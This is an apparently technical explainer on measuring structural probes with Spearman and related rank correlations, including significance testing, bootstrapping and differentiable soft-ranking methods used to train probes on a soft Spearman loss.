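The coarse model scores 0.75 under $\rho_a$, and the detailed model scores higher whenever $w$ is above zero. Schütt and colleagues found that the rank coefficients otherwise perform similarly, and chose $\rho_a$ mainly because it is fast to compute and they could derive its *noise ceiling*, an estimate of how well the true model would score given the noise in the data.

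This advice applies only partly to probes. If the predictions have no ties, $\rho_a$ equals the ordinary Spearman correlation multiplied by $\rho_{\max}$. This multiplier is the same for every probe tested on the same tree, so the two coefficients rank the probes identically. Switching to $\rho_a$ also widens the gap between scores on different tree shapes. A perfect order scores 0.98 on a ten-node chain and 0.48 on a ten-node star. With $\tau_a$, the figures are 0.88 and 0.33.

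The advice does matter if one of the methods being compared outputs whole numbers of edges, as a parser would. Replacing the example probe's distances with edge counts from its own minimum spanning tree would raise the Spearman correlation from 0.926 to 1 without any new information from the network. On a ten-node star, the same replacement would raise the score of a perfect order from 0.69 to 1. Under $\rho_a$ the example scores 0.857 either way. Hewitt and Manning include a baseline that treats each sentence as a left-to-right chain. Its distances also tie, but chains have few ties, so the advantage is small, about 1 per cent for ten words if the calculation ranks all pairs together.

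### Word by word or the whole matrix

The formula for two lists doesn't specify which distances to put in them. For DSpr., Hewitt and Manning make a separate pair of lists for each word, with its gold and predicted distances to the words of its sentence. They average the correlations over all sentences of the same length and then average over the lengths from 5 to 50. In the running example (too short for the official score), the lists for *Dogs* and *black* contain the gold distances 1, 2 and 3 and give a correlation of 1. *Chase* and *cats* each have two words at distance 1 and one at distance 2, so their correlations can be at most 0.87. The average is 0.933, compared with 0.926 for all six pairs together.

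Neither the paper nor *structural-probes*, the guide to its published code, specifies whether a word's list includes the distance from the word to itself. That distance is zero in both lists, so every probe gets it right. Including it raises the correlation in the example from 0.933 to 0.974. Schütt and colleagues leave self-distances out of their comparisons because including them would raise every model's score.

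The choice also affects how to treat a word that is equally far from all the others. In *Dogs often chase cats today*, the other four words all depend on *chase*, so the gold distances from *chase* are 1, 1, 1 and 1. The Spearman correlation is undefined for a constant list. Whoever computes the average must drop the word or assign it a correlation, unless the list also includes the word's zero distance to itself and so is no longer constant. For a probe that orders the distances correctly but predicts no ties, these conventions give quite different results on this sentence.

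| Convention | Score for a perfect order |
|---|---|
| All ten pairs in one list | 0.85 |
| Word by word, with self-distances | 0.86 |
| Word by word, without self-distances, *chase* omitted | 0.77 |
| Word by word, without self-distances, *chase* counted as 0 | 0.62 |

A word in a long sentence rarely governs all the others directly, so constant lists of distances matter mostly for short sentences and small graphs. The self-distance also matters less in long sentences, where it is one value among many. Replicating a score on small graphs requires knowing how constant lists were handled and whether the self-distance was included.

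Diego-Simón and colleagues follow the other main convention, which is to list the entries above the diagonal of each graph's distance matrix and correlate them with the same entries of the gold matrix. Because a distance matrix is symmetric, this *upper triangle* contains every pair once and no self-distances. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* also correlates upper triangles, using human and model judgements of similarity between images. It gives scale invariance as the advantage of Spearman over Pearson correlation, but Pearson correlation is also scale-invariant.

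Using the upper triangle adds many comparisons between word pairs. In a sentence of $n$ words, the word-by-word lists cover only $4/(n+1)$ of all such comparisons, which is 80 per cent for four words, 36 per cent for ten and 19 per cent for twenty. Suppose a probe overestimates distances in one clause, so that two words one edge apart there are predicted to be farther apart than two words two edges apart in another clause. If the two pairs have no word in common, DSpr. never compares them, but the upper triangle includes the comparison and so captures the error. The upper triangle is therefore a more direct test of whether one distance scale holds across a whole sentence.

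Averaging by length gives each length equal weight, however many sentences have it. If a test set held 100 sentences of 20 words and two of 48 words, each 48-word sentence would have 50 times the weight of each 20-word sentence. Hewitt and Manning chose their range to avoid sentences that are trivially short or too rare, which reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. The published code also writes out the average for each length, and these figures are more informative than the single number if test sets differ in their mix of lengths.

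Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022), in *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, applied DSpr. to models that process both images and text. Their probes scored higher on image captions than on the newspaper sentences of the Penn Treebank, which they attribute mostly to the simpler language of captions. Tree shape could also contribute. DSpr. gives each sentence length equal weight, but captions and news sentences of the same length can have trees of different shapes and so different maximum scores. Comparing models on the same captions avoids this problem.

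A third option is to pool the pairs from all sentences, which would expose a scale that varies between sentences. But a sentence of 40 words would contribute 780 pairs and *Dogs chase black cats* only six. Pooling also gives a probe credit for capturing sentence length, since longer sentences tend to contain larger distances. Suppose a probe predicts 1 for every pair in the four-word chain and 2 for every pair in a ten-word chain. Its predictions are identical for all pairs within a sentence, yet its pooled Spearman correlation is 0.31. A pooled score is therefore a useful addition to scores computed within sentences, but it would be misleading to report it instead of them.

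### Why ordinary p-values fail

Software usually returns a p-value along with the correlation. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for Spearman Correlation Coefficient Metric (spearmanr)* describes it as roughly the probability that an uncorrelated system would produce a correlation at least as extreme, and as reasonable for datasets of more than about 500 values. A sentence of 33 words has 528 pairs, which is enough by that standard, but the p-value is still unreliable for distances.

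The usual p-value calculation assumes that the observations are independent. But the 528 distances come from only 33 vectors, and moving one vector changes 32 distances. A single oddly placed word can therefore produce many agreements or disagreements that are counted as independent.

The *Mantel test* deals with this by permuting items instead of distances. It leaves the predicted matrix unchanged, shuffles the labels of the words in the gold tree, and recomputes the correlation. The p-value is the share of many such shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original labelling does. Shuffling labels moves whole rows and columns of the gold matrix together, so each shuffled matrix still describes a tree of the same shape with the same ties. Shuffling individual distances would produce matrices that no tree could have.

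For *Dogs chase black cats*, the test can use all 24 orders of the words. Two of them reproduce the observed score: the original and its mirror image, which swaps *Dogs* with *black* and *chase* with *cats*. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083. The ordinary calculation, which assumes six independent distances, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004 for the same predictions.

Nili and colleagues, who call the procedure stimulus-label randomization, advise against it for fewer than seven items, because six allow only 720 orders. Their toolbox requires 20. Symmetry can be as limiting as a small number of items. On a ten-node star, the shuffled score depends only on which item ends up at the centre, so the more than 3.6 million orders produce at most ten different scores, and a perfect probe cannot get a p-value below 0.1 from one such graph. The ordinary formula would give a p-value of less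 than one in a million. The limit disappears with many sentences, because a researcher can shuffle the words within every sentence and recompute the overall average each time.

*Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* uses this test to compare two matrices of dissimilarities between objects, one based on how the objects look and one on what people know about them. Many entries tie, so the study uses $\tau_a$. The coefficient is 0.01, and 10,000 shuffles give a p-value of 0.10, which is not good evidence that the two matrices are related.

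A small p-value from this test is weak evidence about syntax. The null hypothesis is that the labels can be exchanged at random, and almost any relation between the vectors and the tree is enough to reject it. Neighbouring words are often neighbours in the tree, so a probe that captures only word order would also get a small p-value. Schütt and colleagues raise the same problem for brain data, where even very different representations tend to correlate positively, and they recommend comparing each model with alternatives.

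### Resampling sentences

Permuting labels cannot show that one probe is better than another. As Nili and colleagues point out, it simulates the null hypothesis that the two matrices are unrelated, but comparing probes requires the null hypothesis that both candidates are equally related to the reference. Permuting labels also gives no margin of error for a score.

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a probe's score would vary with a different sample of sentences. It draws sentences from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and computes the score again. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the scores gives the estimate. To compare two probes, the researcher scores both on each new set and looks at the spread of the difference. Because the procedure draws whole sentences, the distances within a sentence stay together and their dependence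 does not distort the estimate.

The bootstrap should draw the largest groups of related distances. Diego-Simón and colleagues test each kind of structure on 50 graphs with 30 descriptions each, so the bootstrap should draw graphs and keep all 30 descriptions of each graph it draws. Drawing from the 1,500 descriptions as if they were independent would make the score look more certain than it is, because all the descriptions of a graph share its gold distances.

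Bootstrapping DSpr. needs extra care because rare lengths have a lot of weight. If only one sentence has 49 words, the bootstrap will leave it out of roughly 37 per cent of the new sets, and the average will then cover one length fewer. Drawing separately within each length keeps all the lengths, but the lone sentence then appears exactly once in every new set and seems to contribute no uncertainty. Merging neighbouring lengths into broader bands before averaging would avoid both problems, but the score would no longer match the published definition.

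With a single large graph, the bootstrap can only resample the graph's items. Some items then appear twice in a new set, and the distance between two copies is zero in both matrices. Schütt and colleagues exclude these entries, which would otherwise inflate every score. Nili and colleagues caution that the basic bootstrap tests are still slightly optimistic.

A further source of variation is the probe's training, which can end in a different matrix $B$ if it starts from different random numbers. It is tempting to draw training runs and sentences at the same time, but Schütt and colleagues show that this overstates the uncertainty. They work with subjects and images, and the algebra is the same for any two factors. Let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the variances due to each factor and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance due to their interaction and to noise. The true variance of the score is approximately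 $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Drawing from one factor alone already picks up the noise once, and drawing from both picks it up three times:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 3\sigma_e^2.$$

Their correction uses three bootstraps, one resampling the sentences, one the training runs, and one both. It combines the resulting variance estimates as $2(\hat\sigma_1^2 + \hat\sigma_2^2) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$, which cancels the surplus noise and approximates how much the score would vary with new sentences and new training runs together.

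## How soft ranking gives ranks a gradient

Spearman correlation can score a finished probe, but it can't be used to train one by gradient descent, which relies on how the score changes when the matrix $B$ changes slightly. A slight change in $B$ almost never changes a rank. In *Dogs chase black cats*, the example probe predicts 1.1 for chase–cats, the third-shortest of the six distances. The pair is still third if the prediction falls to 1.05 or 0.91. If it falls below 0.9, the prediction for Dogs–chase, the two pairs abruptly swap ranks.

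Plotted against the prediction, a rank is a staircase. The slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges. If $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th prediction and $\hat d_j$ the $j$-th predicted distance, the gradient of any rank-based loss $L$ contains this slope as a factor:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \hat d_j}\,\frac{\partial \hat d_j}{\partial B}.$$

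The middle factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, however bad the order is. *Soft ranks* approximate ranks continuously and have useful gradients. Several methods compute them, and they differ in which values get a gradient and in how much time and memory they need.

### Ranking as an optimisation problem

In *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that ranks solve an optimisation problem. They give rank 1 to the largest value, so the list $\theta = (2.9, 1.2, 0.8)$ has the ranks (1, 2, 3). The problem is to multiply each value by a different one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 so that the sum of the products is as small as possible. The true ranks give 2.9 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.7. Swapping the last two ranks gives 8.1, and reversing the whole order gives 11.9. The true ranks give the smallest sum because they match larger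 values with smaller numbers.

So far the candidates are separate points, six for three values and $n!$ for $n$ values. Blondel and colleagues fill in the space between them. The *permutahedron* is the convex hull of all orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$, meaning the orderings themselves and every weighted average of them. For two values it is the line segment from (1, 2) to (2, 1). For three values, the coordinates of every ordering add up to 6, so the six orderings lie in one plane, where they form a regular hexagon centred on (2, 2, 2). With $\mathcal{P}$ for the permutahedron, the ranks are

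$$r(\theta) = \underset{y \in \mathcal{P}}{\arg\min} \; \sum_i y_i \theta_i.$$

This is a *linear programme*, the minimisation of a weighted sum over a region with flat sides. Unless there are ties, the minimum is at a single corner, so adding the interior does not change the answer. It also does not yet provide a gradient, because as $\theta$ changes, the solution stays at one corner until another becomes better, and then jumps there.

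To get rid of the jumps, Blondel and colleagues add a penalty of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i y_i^2$. All the corners have the same sum of squares (14 for three values), and every other point of the permutahedron has a smaller one, so the penalty pulls the solution towards the centre. The *regularization strength* $\varepsilon$ sets how hard it pulls. Completing the square gives

$$\sum_i y_i\theta_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i y_i^2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i \left(y_i + \frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

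The last term does not depend on $y$, so the soft ranks are the *projection* of $-\theta/\varepsilon$ onto the permutahedron, which is the point of the permutahedron closest to $-\theta/\varepsilon$. The closest point of a convex region moves continuously when the target moves, so the soft ranks change without jumps as $\theta$ changes. For $\theta = (2.9, 1.2, 0.8)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the closest point is (1.0, 2.3, 2.7), which lies 30 per cent of the way along the edge from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 3, 2).

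### Finding the closest point by pooling

A list of 20 values already has more than two billion billion orderings, which is too many corners to search one by one. Blondel and colleagues show that the projection reduces to *isotonic regression*, which replaces a list of numbers with the closest list that never rises (or, in other uses, never falls). With the signs arranged to keep the numbers positive, the procedure sorts the values from largest to smallest, divides each by $\varepsilon$ and adds the value's true rank. Isotonic regression then finds the closest list that never rises, and subtracting each value divided by $\varepsilon$ from that list gives the soft ranks.

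| Value | True rank | Sum ($\varepsilon = 1$) | After isotonic regression | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The sums fall from 3.9 to 3.2 but then rise to 3.8, which the regression does not allow. The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm merges 3.2 and 3.8 into a block and gives both entries their average, 3.5. On a longer list, if a new average is higher than the entry before it, the algorithm merges again. Each merge leaves one block fewer, so there are at most $n - 1$ merges, and the algorithm takes time proportional to $n$. Sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, so the whole computation does too. The result is exact, and there is no iteration count or tolerance to choose.

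Blocks appear because of the shape of the permutahedron. It consists of all points whose coordinates add up to $1 + 2 + \dots + n$ and in which no $k$ coordinates add up to less than $1 + \dots + k$. In the example, the soft rank of 2.9 meets one of these limits exactly, since no coordinate may be below 1. The other two soft ranks must therefore add up to 5, but how they divide it depends on the values. In general, if $B$ is a block, $\bar r_B$ the average of its true ranks and $\bar\theta_B$ the average of its values, each member has the soft rank

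$$\tilde r_i = \bar r_B - \frac{\theta_i - \bar\theta_B}{\varepsilon}.$$

The values 1.2 and 0.8 have an average rank of 2.5 and an average value of 1.0, so their soft ranks are 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3 and 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7. Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranking never reverses the order of the values.

### Which values get a gradient

Differentiating this formula shows how each soft rank responds to each value. If $i$ and $j$ are in the same block of $|B|$ values,

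$$\frac{\partial \tilde r_i}{\partial \theta_j} = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{|B|}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. If they are in different blocks, the derivative is zero. The table of all these derivatives, the *Jacobian*, therefore splits into one square per block. Raising 1.2 to 1.3 in the example changes the last two soft ranks to 2.25 and 2.75 and leaves the first alone.

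Training can compute the gradient without writing out the Jacobian. It takes the derivative of the loss with respect to each soft rank, subtracts the average derivative in that rank's block, and divides the result by $-\varepsilon$. These steps together take time proportional to $n$.

A value that is alone in its block gets no gradient, because $1 - 1/1 = 0$. The value 2.9 can move anywhere above 2.5 and its soft rank stays at 1. At 2.5 its sum falls to 3.5, the level of the other block, and the two blocks can merge.

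This can stop training too early. Suppose the correct ranks for the three values are (3, 1, 2), so that 2.9 should come last, and the loss is half the sum of squared differences between soft and correct ranks. The errors are −2, 1.3 and 0.7. The value 2.9 has the largest error but gets no gradient. The other two values get gradients of −0.3 and 0.3, which push them apart. If gradient descent could move all three values freely, it would take these two towards 1.5 and 0.5 and stop there, with 2.9 still ranked first. A probe's predictions all depend on one matrix, so a change that improves one prediction can also move another, but a prediction alone in its block still contributes nothing to the gradient.

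Blondel and colleagues also offer an entropic penalty in place of the quadratic one. It weights the members of a block unequally when averaging their derivatives, and the resulting soft ranks usually look smoother. But it still produces blocks, and a value alone in its block still has a slope of zero.

### The two extremes of ε

Soft ranks equal true ranks if isotonic regression changes nothing. From one sorted value to the next, the sum changes by $1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{i+1})/\varepsilon$, so it never rises if all neighbouring values are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. Each value is then alone in its block, and the gradient is zero unless a gap is exactly $\varepsilon$, where the soft ranks have a kink with a different slope on each side. A very small $\varepsilon$ therefore brings back the original problem.

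At the other extreme, all the values form one block, and the formula becomes

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{n+1}{2} - \frac{\theta_i - \bar\theta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The soft ranks are then a linear function of the values. They preserve the relative spacing of the values, so a correlation computed from them depends on spacing as well as order. Raising $\varepsilon$ further only flattens the line, until every soft rank is close to the average rank $(n+1)/2$.

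The table shows both extremes for the six distances of the running example. As in the earlier sections, ranks count from the shortest distance. Blondel and colleagues count from the largest value, so subtracting each of their soft ranks from $n + 1$ converts it to the order used here.

| Pair | Predicted distance | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.35$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ |
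|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black–cats | 0.6 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.8 | 3.33 |
| Dogs–chase | 0.9 | 2 | 2.10 | 2.4 | 3.39 |
| chase–cats | 1.1 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.8 | 3.43 |
| chase–black | 1.7 | 4 | 4.07 | 4.0 | 3.55 |
| Dogs–cats | 2.0 | 5 | 4.93 | 4.6 | 3.61 |
| Dogs–black | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.69 |

At 0.1, the soft ranks equal the true ranks. At 0.35, the distances form three blocks: the three shortest, the next two, and Dogs–black alone. At 0.5, all the distances are in one block, even though chase–cats and chase–black are 0.6 apart.

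Blondel and colleagues prove that all the values pool once $\varepsilon$ exceeds the largest gap between neighbours, here 0.6. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the pooling rule gives the exact point. Wherever the sorted list is cut in two, the average ranks of the two parts differ by $n/2$. All the values form one block if, for every cut, the average values of the two parts differ by at most $\varepsilon n/2$. For the six predictions, this happens from about $\varepsilon = 0.39$ upwards. Soft ranking gives the true ranks only up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the smallest gap, so the values of $\varepsilon$ that give something between true ranks and a straight line span less than a factor of two.

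Longer lists pool at much smaller values of $\varepsilon$. The averages of two parts of a list can't differ by more than the list's range $R$, so the whole list is sure to pool once $\varepsilon$ reaches $2R/n$. If the 528 distances in a 33-word sentence range from 0 to 10, any $\varepsilon$ above 0.04 makes their soft ranks a linear function of the distances. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 is far above that, which matters for training a probe.

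Only the ratio $\theta/\varepsilon$ enters the projection, so doubling all the values has the same effect as halving $\varepsilon$. Soft ranks, unlike true ranks, can therefore change when all the values are multiplied by the same positive number. With $\varepsilon = 0.39$, the six predictions form a single block. If the predictions are doubled, their soft ranks equal their true ranks and the gradient is zero. Blondel and colleagues point out that a model whose outputs can grow or shrink freely can compensate for the choice of $\varepsilon$ by rescaling them, and they found no need to tune $\varepsilon$ when they trained models to rank labels. In an image-classification experiment, however, they had to tune it, and it helped to squash the scores into the range from 0 to 1 first.

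Cuturi, Teboul and Vert (2019), in *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport*, had already recommended a fuller version of this preparation. They subtract the mean from the values, divide by their spread, and then apply an increasing function such as the logistic curve, which maps every number to between 0 and 1. This restores scale invariance, so the range of useful settings no longer moves with the probe's scale, though it is still narrow. With division by the standard deviation followed by the logistic curve, the six predictions keep their true ranks up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.07 and pool completely from about 0.14. Because the logistic curve is nonlinear, the fully pooled soft ranks are a linear function of the transformed values, not of the original ones.

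### Other ways to soften a rank

The projection has several alternatives. The table shows how much computation each one needs and whether it also produces a *soft permutation matrix*, a grid of weights showing how strongly each value belongs in each position. Rank correlation needs only the ranks, not this matrix.

| Method | Time for $n$ values | Soft permutation matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the permutahedron | $n \log n$ | No |
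| Pairwise sigmoids | $n^2$ | No |
| LapSum | $n \log n$ for ranks | Yes, as a separate operation |
| Optimal transport | $n^2$ per iteration | Yes |
| NeuralSort and SoftSort | $n^2$ | Yes, but only the rows add up to 1 |
| Sorting network | $n (\log n)^2$ for sorted values | Yes, at extra cost |
| SoDeep | One pass through a trained network | No |

*Pairwise sigmoids* are the easiest to understand. The rank of a value is one plus the number of values larger than it, and counting them means asking of each other value whether it is larger, with an answer of 0 or 1. Replacing this abrupt answer with an S-shaped curve gives

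$$\tilde r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \theta_i)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\varepsilon$. With $\tau = 1$, the values 2.9, 1.2 and 0.8 get soft ranks of 1.26, 2.25 and 2.49. Every value has a gradient, including 2.9, whose soft rank has a slope of −0.23. But the slope fades quickly with distance. Two values that are $10\tau$ apart affect each other's soft ranks with a slope of less than $0.00005/\tau$, so a badly misplaced value may hardly move. An older relative from 2008 adds random noise to the values and computes the expected rank, which by Cuturi and colleagues' account took time proportional to $n^3$.

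*LapSum* (Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sum over pairs but avoids computing each pair separately. Its S-shaped curve is the cumulative Laplace distribution, which is $\frac{1}{2}e^{x}$ for negative $x$ and $1 - \frac{1}{2}e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. Because $e^{a-b} = e^{a}e^{-b}$, once the values are sorted, the combined contribution of all the smaller values can be updated from one value to the next with one multiplication and one addition. A second pass in the opposite direction handles the larger values. With a scale of 1, the three example values get soft ranks of 1.15, 2.24 and 2.60. The method has the speed of the projection and gives every value a gradient, although the gradient still fades exponentially with distance.

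LapSum runs in $n \log n$ time, but the evidence for it is mixed. Struski and colleagues tested it on a task in which a network sees images of four-digit numbers and learns to put them in order. LapSum did slightly better than the other methods with three or five images, but with 15 it found the full order in 31.6 per cent of cases, against 41.8 per cent for the best version of NeuralSort. Their comparison of speed and memory, which measured the selection of the largest values, omits Blondel and colleagues' method because that method does not return probabilities. The omission is reasonable for selection, but it leaves out the closest competitor for anyone who only needs ranks.

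*Optimal transport* treats ranking as a problem of moving goods at the lowest cost. Each value is a source with one unit to deliver, each position from 1 to $n$ is a destination with room for one unit, and the cost grows with the distance between a value and a position on a common scale. The lowest-cost plan sends the smallest value to the lowest position, the next smallest to the next, and so on. Cuturi and colleagues add an entropy term that makes each value split its unit over several positions. A value's soft rank is the average of those positions, weighted by the amounts sent to them. They find the plan with *Sinkhorn iterations*, which alternately rescale the rows and the columns of a table until both have the right totals.

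A small $\varepsilon$ makes the plan close to a true ranking, but it needs more iterations and the gradient starts to vanish again. A large $\varepsilon$ spreads every value evenly, so all soft ranks approach the average. Cuturi and colleagues rarely used more than 100 iterations in their settings. They compute the gradient by differentiating through every iteration, which uses a lot of memory.

*NeuralSort*, introduced in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019), avoids iteration by giving every value a score for every position. For the middle position, the score is minus the sum of the value's distances to all the others, which is highest for the median. In the example, the scores of 2.9, 1.2 and 0.8 are −3.8, −2.1 and −2.5, so 1.2 ranks in the middle. Adding twice each value gives the scores for the top position, which are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.9, so 2.9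 ranks first. Subtracting twice each value instead gives the scores for the bottom position, where 0.8 scores highest. A softmax then turns the scores for each position into positive weights that add up to 1, which replaces the hard choice of one value with a soft one.

*SoftSort* (Prillo and Eisenschlos, 2020) simplified this further, to three lines of code. It sorts the values, compares each entry of the sorted list with every original value, and gives closer pairs larger weights.

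In both methods, the weights for each position add up to 1, but the weights that one value receives over all positions may not, so computing ranks takes another step. A SoftSort-style rank applies the softmax across positions for each value instead. With a temperature of 1, the example values get soft ranks of 1.33, 2.26 and 2.49, which add up to 6.08 rather than 6. The difference is small here, but the projection, pairwise sigmoids and LapSum always preserve the total.

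A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare the values at two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Its soft version mixes the two values instead. Given 1.2 and 0.8 and a temperature of 1, a soft step returns about 1.04 and 0.96. A standard design for 4,096 values uses 78 layers and about 160,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 8.4 million possible pairs, and a graphics processor can carry out a whole layer at once. But values can blur a little more at every layer. The network also outputs sorted values, so recovering ranks requires tracking the mixing in a table with $n^2$ entries.

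*SoDeep* (Engilberge, Chevallier and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to do the ranking. The network learns from random lists whose true ranks are computed with an ordinary sorting algorithm. Because it is differentiable, it can then be placed between another model and a rank-based loss. On lists of 100 random numbers, a recurrent network had an average error of 0.0033, a convolutional network 0.0120 and hand-built pairwise sigmoids 0.0350. The ranks can be wrong if a model's scores are distributed differently from the training lists, so Engilberge and colleagues suggest keeping the scores within the range used in training or adding an ordinary loss at the start. Unlike the projection, the network is not guaranteed to preserve the order of its input.

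Published accuracy figures are a poor basis for choosing among these methods. In the task with 15 images of numbers, Cuturi and colleagues report that optimal transport found the full order in 12.6 per cent of cases and NeuralSort in 12.2 per cent. Struski and colleagues quote 41.8 per cent for the same version of NeuralSort on the same kind of task. Differences in training evidently affect accuracy much more here than the choice between NeuralSort and optimal transport.

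### Speed and memory, in 2020 and now

Blondel and colleagues argued for their method mainly on the grounds that it takes less time and memory. They computed soft ranks for batches of 128 random lists of between 100 and 5,000 values. Without gradients, optimal transport ran out of memory at 2,000 values and pairwise sigmoids at 3,000. With gradients, they ran out at 1,000 and 2,500. The table of pairwise comparisons for 128 lists of 3,000 values takes 4.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and computing gradients means storing intermediate results as well. Blondel and colleagues' projection needs memory proportional only to $n$, and its running time hardly changed with the length of the list.

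The advantage disappeared on short lists. When Blondel and colleagues trained an image classifier with 100 classes, optimal transport took 29 hours, the projection 21 and pairwise sigmoids 16. A graphics processor can quickly make the 10,000 pairwise comparisons in parallel, while their pool-adjacent-violators code for the projection ran on the main processor. Unlike pairwise sigmoids, the projection and optimal transport both slightly outperformed the standard classification loss, and their accuracy was similar.

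These measurements describe the software of 2020. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) have since collected most of these methods in two libraries, one for JAX and one for PyTorch. Their JAX version processes the large comparison tables a few rows at a time, so memory grows linearly with $n$ even for NeuralSort and SoftSort, although the time still grows with $n^2$. They also rewrote the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm in JAX, because the original code could not run inside JAX's compiled programs.

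Paulus and colleagues timed soft sorting of 4,096 values, including gradients, on a consumer graphics card. The sorting network took 1.0 millisecond, about 3.8 times as long as ordinary sorting. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds and NeuralSort took 37. Optimal transport was among the slowest. The projection used the least memory, 420 kilobytes. It was not among the three fastest, although it has the best theoretical running time apart from LapSum, which the libraries do not include. The sorting network's speed does not help with rank correlation, because the libraries provide it for sorting but not for ranking. The libraries' default method for soft ranks is NeuralSort.

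For most probes, compute should not determine the choice of method, because even in 2020 all of the methods could handle lists of a few hundred distances, enough for most sentences and small graphs. Which predictions get a gradient and how the soft ranks depend on the scale of the predictions are more important. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* offers Cuturi and colleagues' standardising and squashing as an option for nearly all its methods. It also introduces SmoothSort, a variant of the projection whose entropy term acts on the constraints of the permutahedron. This makes each output depend on every input, so no value is isolated in a block of its own, but the variant is slow.

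*Straight-through estimation* is another way to handle the gap between soft and true ranks. It computes the loss from the true ranks but uses the slopes of the soft ranks for the gradient. The loss is then exact for every $\varepsilon$, but the gradient still has all the weaknesses of the soft ranks, including zeros for values that are alone in a block.

Paulus and colleagues also warn that applying this substitution separately to two functions that are multiplied together can cause an error. By the product rule, the gradient of one factor is multiplied by the true value of the other. If that value is zero, the gradient vanishes even though the soft version has a useful slope. They recommend applying the substitution once, to the whole product, so that the gradient uses soft values throughout.

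## Training a probe on a soft Spearman loss

Soft ranks make it possible to train a distance probe directly on Spearman correlation. Diego-Simón and colleagues do this with their Polar Probe, which reads relations between entities from distances and the types of those relations from directions. For each graph $G$ in a training batch $\mathcal{B}$, they take the upper triangles of the predicted distance matrix $\hat M_G$ and the gold matrix $M_G$, and minimise

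$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{B}} \left(1 - \Psi(\hat M_G, M_G)\right).$$

Here $\Psi$ is the differentiable Spearman correlation, the Pearson correlation of ranks computed by a soft ranking operator. The loss is 0 for a perfect correlation, 1 for none and 2 for a perfect reversal. Every graph has equal weight, regardless of how many entities it contains.

The same matrix $B$ is also trained on a second loss, the *angular loss*. The probe learns a direction for each relation, such as "mother of", and this loss penalises the vector between two related entities when it departs from that direction. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda \mathcal{L}_a$, with $\lambda = 5$ chosen by grid search. Because $B$ is a compromise between order and direction, its rank scores may differ from those of a matrix trained on order alone.

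The loss is hard to reproduce for two reasons. First, Diego-Simón and colleagues describe the ranking operator as Sinkhorn-based but attribute it to Blondel and colleagues, whose operator is the projection and uses no Sinkhorn iterations. The two kinds of operator give different gradients, which affects training. Second, the paper does not state the regularization strength $\varepsilon$. Depending on $\varepsilon$ and the size of the predictions, the same formula can behave like Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation or something in between.

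### One set of predictions at several scales

The six gold distances of *Dogs chase black cats* have the mid-ranks 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 6, and the example probe predicts 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4. With $\varepsilon = 1$, all six predictions fall into one block, since they do so from about 0.39 upwards. Their soft ranks are then a linear function of the predictions. Pearson correlation ignores linear changes, so $\Psi$ is simply the Pearson correlation between the raw predictions and the gold ranks:

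$$\Psi = \frac{5.8}{\sqrt{2.415 \times 15}} = 0.964.$$

The true Spearman correlation is 0.926, the highest score that untied predictions can get on this sentence. The soft score can be higher because soft ranks, unlike true ranks, can be nearly equal.

Multiplying the predictions by 10 separates every pair by at least 2. The soft ranks then equal the predictions' exact ranks, so the score is 0.926 and the gradient is zero. The table also shows the intermediate scales and a second loss that Blondel and colleagues use.

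| Predictions multiplied by | Soft Spearman score | Loss, $1 - \Psi$ | Half the squared difference of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 2.91 |
| 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.074 | 1.25 |

The order of the predictions is the same in every row, so a Spearman correlation used for evaluation would be 0.926 throughout. The soft loss, however, depends on the scale of the predictions. It is constant up to a factor of about 2.57, while the predictions form one block. It is constant again from a factor of 5 upwards, but there it can no longer train the probe.

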